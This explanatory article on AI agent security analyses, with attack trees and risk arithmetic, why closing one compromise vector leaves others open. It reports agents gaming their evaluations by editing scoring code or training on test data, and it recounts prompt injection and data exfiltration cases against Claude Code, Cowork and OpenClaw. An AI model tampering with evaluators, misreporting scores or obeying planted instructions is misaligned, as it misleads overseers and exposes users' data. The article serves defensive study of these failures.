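# Why closing one attack vector on an AI agent can leave another open

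## How an AI agent can be compromised through different channels

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as running code, reading files or sending messages, over many steps. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, turns some of that text into actions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the scaffold presents the conversation so far to the model, picks out any tool call in the reply, executes it, appends the result and starts again. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

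The tools that make an agent useful also create more ways for a run to go wrong. The agent may report a score that its work did not earn, send a customer's details to a stranger, or follow instructions that a stranger hid in a web page. Engineers have defences against each of these, but a defence that stops one often does nothing to stop the others. The reason depends on what information goes where and what the defence restricts.

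### A coding agent and its channels

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent to build software that sorts a company's incoming customer messages by urgency. The agent gets a folder containing old messages that staff have labelled, split into a training set and a test set, and a script that computes accuracy on the test set. It can search the web and the company's internal documents, keep notes between sessions, and ask a second agent to clean up data. It writes training code, runs it, checks the score and revises the code. After some hours, it returns a trained model and a short report with an accuracy figure.

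Rank and colleagues gave such agents ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access to improve raw language models' performance on a chosen test. Fortune (2026) reported on autoresearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that runs training experiments on its own; Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, left it working on company data overnight, and it ran 37 experiments. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) most closely matches the example, with the training script, scoring script and data in one folder that the agent could edit.

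A channel is a path by which information or access passes into, out of or within an agent system. The example has nine.

| Channel | What passes through it in the example |
|---|---|
| User request | The employee's description of the task and its rules |
| Tool results | Output of a training run, error messages, web pages |
| Retrieved documents | The company's guide to labelling messages |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, which the agent rereads |
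| Messages between agents | The request to the data-cleaning agent, and its reply |
| Files | Training data, test data, the agent's own code |
| Scoring code | The script that computes accuracy |
| Outgoing links | Web addresses and outside services that the agent contacts, with whatever data the request carries |
| Final answer | The report and the accuracy figure |

Scoring code is also a file, of course. It gets its own row because whoever can edit it decides what the score means.

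An agent can both write to its memory and read from it, so text it saved on Monday can shape what it does on Friday. In the design that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, both the agent and the program hosting it can write entries to a store, and a search step later selects a few entries and inserts them into the model's next prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that without stored state, a planted instruction affects one session, while memory can carry it into later ones.

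Other papers divide the system differently, mostly because they study different failures. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) studies privacy, so it gives system logs their own channel and does not need one for scoring code. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorts attacks by where they enter, and treats what the agent observes, such as the state of its files or a screenshot, as an entry point separate from tool responses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, adds the supply chain, meaning the outside components that developers build into an agent. The nine channels above do not include the supply chain.

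### Vectors, compromises and defences

An attack vector, or vector, is one distinct way of causing a compromise, using one or more channels. The same channel can also serve several vectors, as the files in the example serve at least two. After opening a file, the agent could train its model on the test messages, which would make the score invalid, or it could copy customers' messages to somewhere outsiders can read them, which would expose private data.

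A single attack vector can also need several channels. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from older security practice. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For example, the source could be a web page with hidden instructions, and the sink could be the agent's ability to contact an outside address. Longer chains also occur. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) puts some attacks in two categories, such as those in which hostile text arrives in a tool's output and is then stored in memory.

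A compromise is a run in which a protected property fails: the score is not genuine, private data leaks, or the agent follows an outsider's instructions. If the training code tries to open the test set and the system blocks it, the run contains an attempt at cheating but no compromise. Atinafu and Cohen label such runs separately. A defence is any measure meant to keep a vector from leading to a compromise, such as making the scoring script read-only.

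### When the agent games its own evaluation

Some of the literature covers cases where the agent itself is the source of the problem, without any attack. NIST separates these cases from adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors, since a model that nobody has tampered with may still follow the letter of its goal against the intent. The industry list *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) makes a similar distinction, listing "rogue agents" separately from hijacked goals, poisoned memory and forged messages.

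The problem lies mainly with the evaluator, which is the code, tests or judge that scores an agent's work. In the example it is the accuracy script, but it may also be a suite of software tests or a second language model that grades essays. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, an agent that cannot train a good classifier is reward hacking if it breaks the rules by submitting somebody else's. One of the agents that Rank and colleagues tested did almost exactly this after its own training attempts had failed.

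Two vectors are common. Evaluator tampering means changing how the score is computed or reported. In early runs of PostTrainBench, an OpenAI Codex coding agent edited the evaluation software so that it gave higher scores. Train/test leakage means using held-out test data or answers to build the solution that will be tested on them. A model that has memorised the answers will do well on the test but may be useless on new inputs. Rank and colleagues caught an agent running MiniMax M2.5 that had loaded an entire test of graduate-level science questions and repeated it ten times in its training data. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes another form of leakage in software repair, where an agent retrieves the original developers' fix instead of debugging the program.

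Hamin and Edelman, who work on evaluations at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, use two broader terms. Solution contamination occurs when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer, such as a walkthrough on the web. Grader gaming occurs when a model exploits a gap in the scoring, even without tampering with the evaluator. In one of their examples, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular vulnerability but instead crashed it by flooding it, and the automated scoring accepted this as a success.

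An agent can also hack its reward without reading a forbidden file. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an evaluator they could not edit and planted the shortcut in the data. In the example, messages from the same customers might appear in both the training set and the test set, and some customers might nearly always write about urgent problems. A program that memorises customers and ignores what they wrote would score well on the test set but fail on messages from new customers.

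Researchers define cheating by an agent differently, so the same run could count as honest under one definition but not under another. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines hacking by what the agent does. Altering the tests counts even if the agent's answer is correct, but merely reading them does not. Prasad and colleagues judge the submitted solution, so an agent that looked at the test answers could still pass as honest if its final work did not depend on them. Atinafu and Cohen record any opening of a test file during training as a leakage attempt.

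An agent can compromise a run without intending to. Rank and colleagues describe a public dataset whose "train" portion contained the evaluation questions, and an agent that often trained on it because, on their reading, it failed to notice. The word "cheating" fits that case badly, but the run was still compromised because the score was invalid.

### When an outsider steers the agent or takes its data

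An agent can also be the victim of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads so that it obeys them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One applicant hides text in their CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because it works without access to the recruiter's system. When the planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions, NIST calls it agent hijacking.

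The weakness arises because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools as one continuous sequence of text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that only markers in that sequence separate them. Databases had a similar problem, which engineers solved by making the database treat certain input as data, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no such separation to enforce, and calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges misuses.

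*Risky-Bench* (2026) describes three levels of attacker control. An attacker may reach only the inputs the agent exposes, may alter its memory and tool outputs, or may rewrite the instructions that govern it. Hostile instructions can also arrive through a legitimate user, the channel an agent has most reason to trust. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) recounts a security exercise in which a phishing message tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plausible request to collect login credentials and send them to an outside address.

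Data can leak without an attacker, so leaks do not fit neatly into either category, agents that cheat or agents that outsiders attack. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a medical scheduling agent that gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent, which only had to verify something. They count this as a leak because they hold agents to data minimisation, the principle that a system should share only what the task requires. Someone who worries only about outsiders might call it an exposure, since nobody outside the system had yet read the record. The coding agent would do the same if it forwarded customers' names and telephone numbers to the data-cleaning agent, which needs only the text of the messages.

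The agent might edit the accuracy script because it is chasing a higher score, or because a document it retrieved contained an instruction to do so. Locking the script works in both cases. A filter that searches documents for planted instructions can help only in the second, because in the first there are none to find.

### What a defence acts on

Some measures act on the model itself, such as training or a prompt rule that forbids using the test data. According to InfoQ, Anthropic says these measures influence behaviour but cannot guarantee it. Other measures set limits around the model by restricting read access, write access, content or destination. A measure can restrict more than one of these, and which ones it restricts determines what it can cover.

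Read access is what the agent, or a program it starts, can open. Atinafu and Cohen block the training code from opening the test files, which guards against leakage by that route. The same kind of limit can protect privacy, since an agent that never receives customers' telephone numbers cannot pass them on. But limiting read access does not stop the agent from editing the scoring script.

An agent's write access is the set of things it can change. Prasad and colleagues made their evaluator read-only. Atinafu and Cohen instead let the agent alter its own copy of the scoring code, but take the official score from a clean copy outside the agent's folder. Neither method hides the test answers, and in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, blocking only tampering or only access to the answers left the other vector open. Write limits also matter outside scoring. Engineers at Anthropic note that a company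 can deploy an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can also change live records.

Some defences inspect the text or data itself. A filter may check incoming documents for planted instructions, or remove personal details from the final answer. It can only catch what passes through it, and El Yagoubi and colleagues observe that common output filters do not inspect messages between agents or writes to memory. The filter must also recognise an attack when it sees one. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. OpenAI compares detecting a well-made prompt injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

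A company can restrict where its agent sends data by letting it contact only a short list of approved addresses. This limit still holds if a filter misses planted text and the agent obeys it. OpenAI's Safe Url considers both destination and content. It is designed to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party, and then it either asks the user or blocks the transfer. Neither control stops an agent from sending a report with a falsified accuracy figure, because the report goes to its intended recipient.

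Approving an address can also permit more than intended. InfoQ describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for less technical users. A malicious file caused the agent to upload a user's files to an account the attacker controlled on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. The check treated any approved address as a safe recipient. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the credential issued for that session, so the check now covers the account as well as the address.

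An agent's file and network limits can depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why Claude Code's sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work freely, needs both. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any sensitive file it could read. If only the network were limited, the agent could use its unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and get onto the network anyway.

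## The reasoning: why protection on one vector does not carry over to another

Claude Code's need for both file and network limits is one case of a general problem. A false score, a data leak or a hijacking is enough on its own to compromise a run, and each can happen in several ways. The defender has to block every one of those ways, because an attacker, or an agent chasing a score, needs only one that works.

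### Attack trees

Security engineers often draw this as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it branching out below. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. These are alternatives, so they sit under an "or" node, and the goal is possible if any one of them is. Overhearing the combination is an "and" node, which is possible only if everything below it is, because the thief has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

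The coding agent that sorts customer messages would have a tree something like this:

- Compromise: any of
  - The score is not honest: any of
    - the agent edits the scoring script
    - the agent trains on the test data
  - Customer data escapes: all of
    - the agent reads the data
    - the agent sends it out by an open route, such as email or a web address
  - The agent follows an outsider's instructions: all of
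    - planted text reaches the agent
    - the agent obeys it

Locking the scoring script removes one line. The rule at the top is still "any of".

Schneier also put prices on the branches. An "and" node costs the sum of its children, while an "or" node costs only as much as its cheapest child. In his invented figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment was to bribe someone who knew the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to make threats for that amount, so the last $20,000 of the increase adds no protection.

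His other example was PGP, a program for encrypting email. People worried about whether its keys should be 1024 or 2048 bits long, when an intruder could record the passphrase as the user typed it. Schneier compared the longer key to an enormous stake in the ground that the enemy can walk around.

*Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Mauw and Oostdijk, later defined a tree formally as a list of alternative attacks, each a collection of steps that the attacker must carry out. Their example lists three ways to enter a building: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. A defender can stop one attack by blocking whichever of its steps is cheapest to block, but has to do this for every attack on the list to stop them all, and the costs add up.

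Adding up the defences needed for each attack overstates the total if the attacks share a step, because one defence at that step can stop them all. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) found such shared steps when they drew attack trees for a healthcare assistant built on a language model. In a simplified tree for leaking patient records, the attacker first has to gain control of what goes into the prompt, either by intercepting traffic or by being a malicious user, and then has to make a prompt injection work. Encrypting the traffic makes interception harder but does nothing about a malicious user who already has an account. A defence against the injection applies to both routes.

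Shared steps can also help the attacker. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives the example of an office with a turnstile and a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge that opens both costs $100. Adding the lowest cost of passing each obstacle separately gives $110, but the badge gets the intruder past both for $100. A perfect defence against forged badges would therefore raise the cost of the cheapest attack by only $10.

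*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) applies this kind of analysis to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read files and send messages. In its scenario, a developer lets the agent handle customer support email, and a malicious customer sends it hidden instructions to collect other customers' records. The attack has two parts, manipulating the agent and getting the data out, and each has several possible vectors. *MATRA* rates how likely each vector is to work, takes the highest rating within each part, and then takes the lower of the two results, because the attack fails if either part does. It combines this rating with the severity of the harm to get a risk score.

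With no sandbox, the score was 9, or "very high". Cutting the sandbox off from the network left the score at 9, even though the control worked as designed. The defence was based on the assumption that data leaves only through commands run inside the sandbox, but the email tool ran outside it, and the developer's messaging app automatically fetched links in the agent's replies. The score fell to 3, "moderate", once the analysis also included a list of permitted email recipients and a filter for links that carried data. The scores are expert judgements on a coarse scale and do not measure how often attacks succeed.

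### Layers and coverage

In the OpenClaw scenario, the chance of manipulating the agent stayed high throughout, but the risk fell because the agent had no easy way left to send the data. The tree joins these two steps with an "and", so the attack needs both, and an obstacle at either one can stop it. Layers of defence can work for the same reason.

Suppose a company uses two filters to check every web page for planted instructions. One misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past the better filter also gets past the weaker one, 10% get past both and the weaker filter adds nothing. Two filters built on the same language model could easily let through close to 10%, which would be a common-cause failure.

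The miss rates of two filters multiply only when both filters cover the same vector. Suppose attackers plant text in both web pages and company documents in every run, and each attack always works if there is no filter. The company can run two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks, with unrelated misses. If it puts both on web pages, attacks there succeed only 1% of the time, but the documents are unprotected, so every run is compromised. If it puts one on each vector, attacks through web pages succeed 10% of the time, but both attacks fail in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of runs, so only 19% are compromised.

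Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to describe both arrangements. If one wall surrounds a city, the city is only as safe as the wall's lowest point, which economists call the "weakest link" case. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, which is the "best shot" case. The best-shot rule matches the pessimistic calculation for two filters, in which the weaker one adds nothing. Covering every attack vector is a weakest-link problem, so strengthening the defense on a vector that is already well protected does not help.

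Two defences are layers if an attack has to get past both. The email list and the link filter in the OpenClaw example cover different ways for data to leave, so neither makes up for a failure of the other. But a filter on incoming email would be a layer on top of both, because the malicious customer has to get an instruction to the agent before any data can go out.

### How much risk is left

The coding agent can illustrate how the risks combine. Suppose that the agent attempts both ways of faking its score in every run. Editing the scoring script works with probability 0.6, and training on the test data works with probability 0.4. If success with one says nothing about success with the other, the score is honest only when both fail, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total risk is therefore 0.76. For any number of such vectors, where vector i succeeds with probability p_i, the formula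 is

P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

The symbol Π means the terms for all the vectors are multiplied together. *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives a general formula for trees with both kinds of node, which adds up the probability of every combination of steps that reaches the goal. For a single "or" node, it reduces to the formula above.

Locking the scoring script takes the risk from 0.76 to 0.4. This is a gain of 0.36, although the vector it closed worked 60% of the time. The missing 0.24 comes from runs in which both kinds of cheating would have worked, and in those runs the lock makes no difference to the outcome. A defence gets credit only for the runs in which its vector would have succeeded and all the others would have failed:

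gain from closing vector i = p_i · Π_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Many defences only make an attack harder, which is how Nagaraja and Bahsi model them. In that case, the reduction in p_i replaces p_i in the calculation. Cutting the success of script editing from 0.6 to 0.3 would gain 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

A defence can be necessary even if it has no measurable benefit alone. Suppose that training on the test data always works. Adding the lock then leaves the total risk at 1, so someone who tested the lock by counting compromises would conclude that it was useless. But hiding the test data without the lock would leave a risk of 0.6, and only the two together bring the risk to zero.

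The total also treats every compromise as equally bad. A company that stops its customers' telephone numbers from leaking has reduced the harm, even if the accuracy figure is still false in every run. Van hamme and colleagues rate harm separately from likelihood, so an analysis like theirs would show that improvement.

All of this assumed that the two kinds of success are unrelated. Without that assumption, the individual probabilities give only a range:

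max p_i ≤ P ≤ min(1, Σp_i)

The total risk is at least the risk from the most successful vector and at most the sum of the risks from all vectors, capped at 1. For the coding agent, the total risk is therefore between 0.6 and 1.

| How the two kinds of cheating overlap | Total risk | Risk after locking the script | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test data works only in runs where editing the script also works | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
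| Success with one says nothing about the other | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| They never both work in the same run | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The same lock reduces risk three times as much in the bottom row as in the top row. The remaining risk is 0.4 in every row, provided the lock does not change how well the other kind of cheating works.

An analyst may also need to decide whether an attacker tries every route or picks one. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg list a "maximum probability" measure, which takes the highest value at each "or" node and fits an attacker who makes one well-chosen attempt. The OpenClaw analysis used the same rule. The choice matters most when there are many mediocre vectors. If ten vectors each work 10% of the time, the risk is 10% under the maximum rule, but 65% if the attacker tries them all and their successes are independent. Closing one of the ten lowers the 65% to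 61%. Van hamme and colleagues say their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and recommend looking at the full set of open vectors as well as the easiest one.

### Two meanings of "independent"

People who say that two vectors are independent may mean either of two things. The causal meaning is that a defence on vector A does not change how often an attack on vector B succeeds. The statistical meaning is that the two succeed together exactly as often as chance would predict:

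P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B)

The formula for total risk is valid only if the vectors are statistically independent. The claim that protection does not carry over is about causal independence, meaning that protecting one vector does not protect another. Either kind of independence can hold without the other.

Suppose that half of the coding agent's tasks are hard and that it cheats only on those. On a hard task, editing the script and training on the test data each work 80% of the time, independently of each other. Over all tasks, each works in 40% of runs. If they were statistically independent across all tasks, both would work in 16% of runs, but both work in 32% because all of the successes fall on the hard tasks. Locking the script doesn't change the test file, so training on the test data still works in 40% of runs. The vectors are therefore causally independent even though they are statistically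 dependent. The total risk falls from 48% to 40%, whereas the formula would have predicted a fall from 64% to 40%.

Defending against one attack can make another more successful, even when the two were statistically independent before the defence. Suppose attackers plant instructions in company documents, where they work in 60% of runs, and in web pages, where they work in 40%. Both work in 24% of runs, as expected for independent attacks (0.6 × 0.4). The company then blocks a large share of its documents as suspicious. With fewer documents available, the agent searches the web more often, and the web page attack now works in 70% of runs. Anyone who had relied on the earlier independence would have expected it to work in at most 40%.

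A defence against one attack vector could also reduce the risk from another. For instance, a warning about documents might make the agent more careful with web pages. Records from the undefended system cannot show whether the defence helps or harms, however many runs they cover, because none of those runs include the defence. Measuring its effect requires running the web attack with the document defence on and again with it off.

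By the same reasoning, a strong correlation between two vectors is no evidence that closing one will close the other. In the example with hard tasks, the two kinds of cheating were strongly correlated, yet the lock had no effect on one of them.

### When attackers move to the open vector

So far, every run has used every vector, but real attackers often choose one. Suppose that 90% of attempts to hijack an agent come through web pages and 10% through documents, and that half of the attempts on each vector succeed. The company then closes the web vector completely. If the attackers who used it carry on as before, only attempts through documents can succeed, and the overall success rate falls from 50% to 5%. If they all switch to documents, the rate returns to 50%. If half of them switch, it is 27.5%.

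An attempt through documents succeeds half the time in all of these cases, so the vectors are causally independent in the sense above. The defence changed only the number of people trying the document attack. Before the defence, nine out of ten compromises in the company's incident log would have come through web pages. Closing that vector would have looked like solving 90% of the problem, because even an accurate log of past compromises could not show where the attackers would go next.

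How many attackers would switch depends partly on how well the alternative works. If attempts through documents had succeeded only 20% of the time, the overall success rate after a complete switch would have been 20%.

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes a real case involving payment cards. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, but it rose sharply in purchases made without the physical card and at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, where criminals used copies of British cards. The banks had correctly predicted that lost and stolen cards would become less useful to criminals within the UK, but they had not foreseen how fast criminals would adapt. Losses from purchases without a card went well beyond the forecast.

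Criminals do not always move to another target, though. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender chooses which threats to guard against in each round, and the attacker takes the cheapest one left, but only if the attack is profitable. In one set of calculations with 25 threats, a defender who knew exactly what each attack would cost did best by blocking 11, and no attacks followed. The other 14 were still open but would have cost the attacker more than they brought in.

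Varian reaches a similar result for a contest of effort between one attacker and one defender. Each has a cost of effort and a benefit from winning. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must make as much effort as it can while the attacker keeps attacking. Prompt injection probably favours the attacker, since writing another version of a planted instruction takes almost no effort. A defender might do better to reduce what an attacker gains from a successful attack.

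Böhme and Moore also argue that it can be sensible to leave some holes open and see which ones attackers use. In their model, with moderate uncertainty about the costs of attacks, a defender who had to choose every defence in advance did best with 12 and was attacked in 2.4% of rounds. A defender who could add more later started with 9 and was attacked in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on security spending was 53% instead of 31%. The strategy depends on noticing attacks, and a falsified accuracy figure may look just like a good result, whereas a stolen payment eventually appears on somebody's statement. The model also leaves out losses to other people, such as customers whose data is leaked.

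Attackers may keep using the same vector for simpler reasons. They may not know about the other vector or have access to it. A customer who can email a support agent usually cannot edit the company's internal documents. Instructions that somebody planted on a web page last year do not change automatically when the company installs a filter.

Accidents do not shift to another vector when one is closed either. Van hamme and colleagues consider an agent that, while handling a developer's routine request, writes a database update without the condition that should limit it to certain records, and so corrupts customers' bookings. Giving the agent read-only access to the database lowers their risk score for this scenario from 6 to 3. Because the corruption is accidental, nobody is looking for a way around that restriction. The agent that trained on a public dataset without noticing that it contained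 the test questions also made an accidental mistake. Locking the scoring script would not prevent that mistake, but there is no obvious reason it would make the mistake more common.

An agent that deliberately games its evaluation is harder to predict. It lacks a thief's financial motive and may not have planned anything, but its task gives it a reason to keep trying. An agent that revises its work until its score rises may find the scoring script locked and open the test data instead. Another may edit the script when this is easy and do the task properly when it is not. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by locking the script and counting how often the agent then tries to open the test data.

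## Evaluator tampering and test-data leakage: an experiment with two separate defences

Atinafu and Cohen ran this kind of test in 2026 with RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark for agents that train machine-learning models. They protected the scoring code, the test data, both or neither in different runs, and counted tampering and leakage separately in every run. Earlier benchmarks for such agents mostly recorded the score, which cannot be used to tell whether the agent trained a better model or falsified the result.

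### One episode from start to finish

Each run, or episode, starts with a fresh copy of the code and data folder, so the agent's changes from earlier episodes don't carry over. The agent edits files by submitting patches, which are lists of changes. The benchmark keeps every patch, so anyone checking the episode later can see whether and how the agent altered the scoring code.

The edited training code then runs while a logger records which files it opens. After training, the scoring code computes a single figure, such as accuracy, which the agent reports as its result. The benchmark compares this figure with a trusted reference. In runs with a locked evaluator, the reference comes from a clean copy of the scoring code that the agent cannot edit. Detection software uses the patches, the file log and the two figures to label the episode.

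Suppose the agent that sorts customer messages has a model that gets 70% of the test messages right, and the agent edits the scoring script to print 95%. The reference score is still 70%, so the mismatch reveals the tampering. If the agent instead trains on the test messages and gets 95% of them right, the two scores agree, and only the file log reveals the leak.

### Four combinations of two defences

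Atinafu and Cohen call the four combinations regimes. In the "mutable" regime, the agent can edit the scoring code and its training code can open the test files. In the "evalhashlock" regime, the benchmark protects the scoring by checking a hash of the scoring code (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file) and taking the official score from clean code. The "train_deny" regime leaves the scoring code editable but stops the training code from opening the test files. The "full_locked" regime applies both defences.

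An agent may leave an open vector unused only because it never generates the attack. Atinafu and Cohen therefore used scripted attacks, which try the same prepared form of tampering or leakage every time, to find out what each regime could stop.

| Regime | Scoring protected | Test files blocked | Tampering succeeds | Leakage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mutable | No | No | 100% | 100% |
| evalhashlock | Yes | No | 0% | 100% |
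| train_deny | No | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| full_locked | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Each defence reduced the vector it targeted from 100% to 0% and left the other at 100%. This held across three machine-learning tasks and two language models.

An overall rate of dishonest scores would have hidden this pattern. With both attacks running in every episode, it would have been 100% in each of the first three regimes.

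### Why neither defence can do the other's job

People read a score as an estimate of how well a model will do on inputs it has never seen. Call that real performance G, and call the reported score R. Between them is S, the score that clean scoring code would give the same model on the test data. The total inflation then has two parts:

R − G = (R − S) + (S − G)

Tampering creates the gap between R and S, because the agent reports something other than what the clean code would compute. Leakage creates a gap between S and G, because the model does better on the test data than it would on anything new. (Luck in which examples end up in the test set also affects S − G, but a large test set keeps that part small.)

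The following invented figures show both gaps for the message-sorting agent, in percentage points of accuracy.

| What the agent does | Reported score R | Clean score S | Accuracy on new messages G | R − S | S − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits the scoring script | 95 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Trains on the test messages | 95 | 95 | 68 | 0 | 27 |
| Does both | 99 | 95 | 68 | 4 | 27 |

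Locking the evaluator forces R to equal S. If the agent cheats in both ways, the lock lowers the reported score from 99 to 95, which is still inflated by 27 points. The clean code correctly counts how many test messages the model gets right, but the model gets them right because it has memorised the answers.

Blocking the test files has the opposite weakness, because the agent can still edit the scoring script. It has to train a model without the test data, and that model would score 70 on the original script, but the edited script prints 99. The file log shows no access to the test data, since the agent didn't need it to change the score.

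Leakage needs read access to the answers, and tampering needs write access to something that determines the score. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a system for checking the integrity of agent benchmarks, treats both as part of one path from what the agent could observe or modify to the final reward.

Agents have also leaked test data in benchmarks that score a finished model, such as PostTrainBench, which measures the performance of the model an agent submits. When Rank and colleagues extended their evaluation to more agents, they found 23 contamination flags across five of them. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in any run. Most commonly, an agent had loaded the evaluation dataset from a public hosting site and trained on it. Other agents put evaluation questions into their training data and presented them as "synthetic" examples, or worked backwards from the evaluation to decide what training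 data to generate. Even a scorer that had not been tampered with would give all of these models inflated scores.

train_deny assumes that the local test files are the only copy of the answers. The dataset is public, so blocking those files still leaves a copy on the web. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training agents to repair software, deals with the same problem. In pilot runs without restrictions, agents recovered the original developers' fix from later versions of the project or from public code-hosting services.

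The training setup in that paper uses different controls for the two vectors. To prevent leakage, it removes later versions from the agent's copy of the project and rejects task descriptions that give away the fix. Reviewers also check the run records for answers the agent fetched from outside, which no control on the local copy could detect. To prevent tampering, the setup takes only the agent's code changes, applies them to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. According to the paper, these controls "operate at different boundaries".

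One of its controls partly covers both vectors. The hidden tests are added only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't edit or read them. Making the tests read-only would prevent only the editing. But hiding the tests doesn't prevent an agent from finding the original fix online, so the audit of outside retrieval is still necessary.

### What agents did without a script

Scripted attacks show which vectors are open but not how often an agent would use them. Atinafu and Cohen also ran "natural agents", which worked on the tasks without a prepared attack. These agents attempted evaluator tampering in about 50% of episodes, but the benchmark recorded no leakage attempts in any regime.

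Tampering succeeded in the mutable and train_deny regimes and fell to zero in both regimes that locked the evaluator. Leakage never occurred in the natural runs, so the lock alone protected these agents' scores as well as the two defences together did. But the scripted attacks show that leakage was still possible when the test files weren't blocked, and a different agent could have exploited it. The natural runs alone would therefore understate the value of blocking those files.

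These runs also give first evidence that an agent may not turn to the test data when the scoring code is locked. But these agents had also left the test data alone when everything was open, so they may never have considered using it or may not have been capable of it. An agent also has no reason to try something else until it learns that its edit has failed, which it would never learn if it submitted its patches and stopped.

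An integrity check is of little use if it regularly flags honest agents, so Atinafu and Cohen included benign controls, which are runs with no attack. None of these were falsely flagged in any regime. However, the reported figure differed from the reference in 7 of 120 runs with one language model (5.8%) and 4 of 120 with the other (3.3%), always in the mutable regime. Atinafu and Cohen call this drift and label such runs inconclusive.

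Such differences can arise when the same program runs twice, for example because parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order. A benchmark that treated every mismatch as cheating would have flagged 11 honest runs. However, an agent that inflated its score slightly could produce a mismatch of the same size and also be labelled inconclusive. The patch history can help distinguish tampering from ordinary drift by showing whether the scoring code was edited.

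Applying both defences also increased the median episode time, by about 2% over the mutable regime in the benign controls. With natural agents, the increase was roughly 25–31% for both regimes that locked the evaluator, while train_deny stayed closer to the mutable regime. The extra time went on integrity checks and computing the trusted score.

The difference between 2% and 25–31% may arise because the checks take a roughly fixed time and the natural episodes were shorter. Fifteen seconds of checks would add 2% to an episode of twelve and a half minutes but 25% to an episode of one minute. If so, the percentage would be a poor guide to the time added when an agent trains a model for ten hours.

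For these agents, the defence that stopped real attempts added most of the overhead. Blocking the test files stopped nothing the agents had tried, but it added little overhead, so it is easier to justify as a precaution.

### Are the two failures independent?

The scripted results support the view that tampering and leakage are causally independent, since each defence left the other attack just as successful as before. They cannot be used to test statistical independence, because each scripted attack succeeded in either every run of a regime or none, and an event that always or never happens is statistically independent of everything else by definition. The same problem applies to the natural agents, which never leaked data.

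Even the causal result partly reflects the experiment's design. Atinafu and Cohen built one defence to protect the scoring code and another to restrict access to the test files, then wrote an attack for each. There was little reason to expect that protecting the scoring code would stop a program from opening the test data, so the neat pattern in the table partly confirms that the software worked as intended.

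That is still worth checking, because the two defences could have interacted. For example, if the lock had moved the test labels along with the scoring code, it would also have hindered leakage. The experiment rules this out for its own software but not for other systems. If the scoring code and test labels are both kept on a separate machine, one barrier might well stop both attacks.

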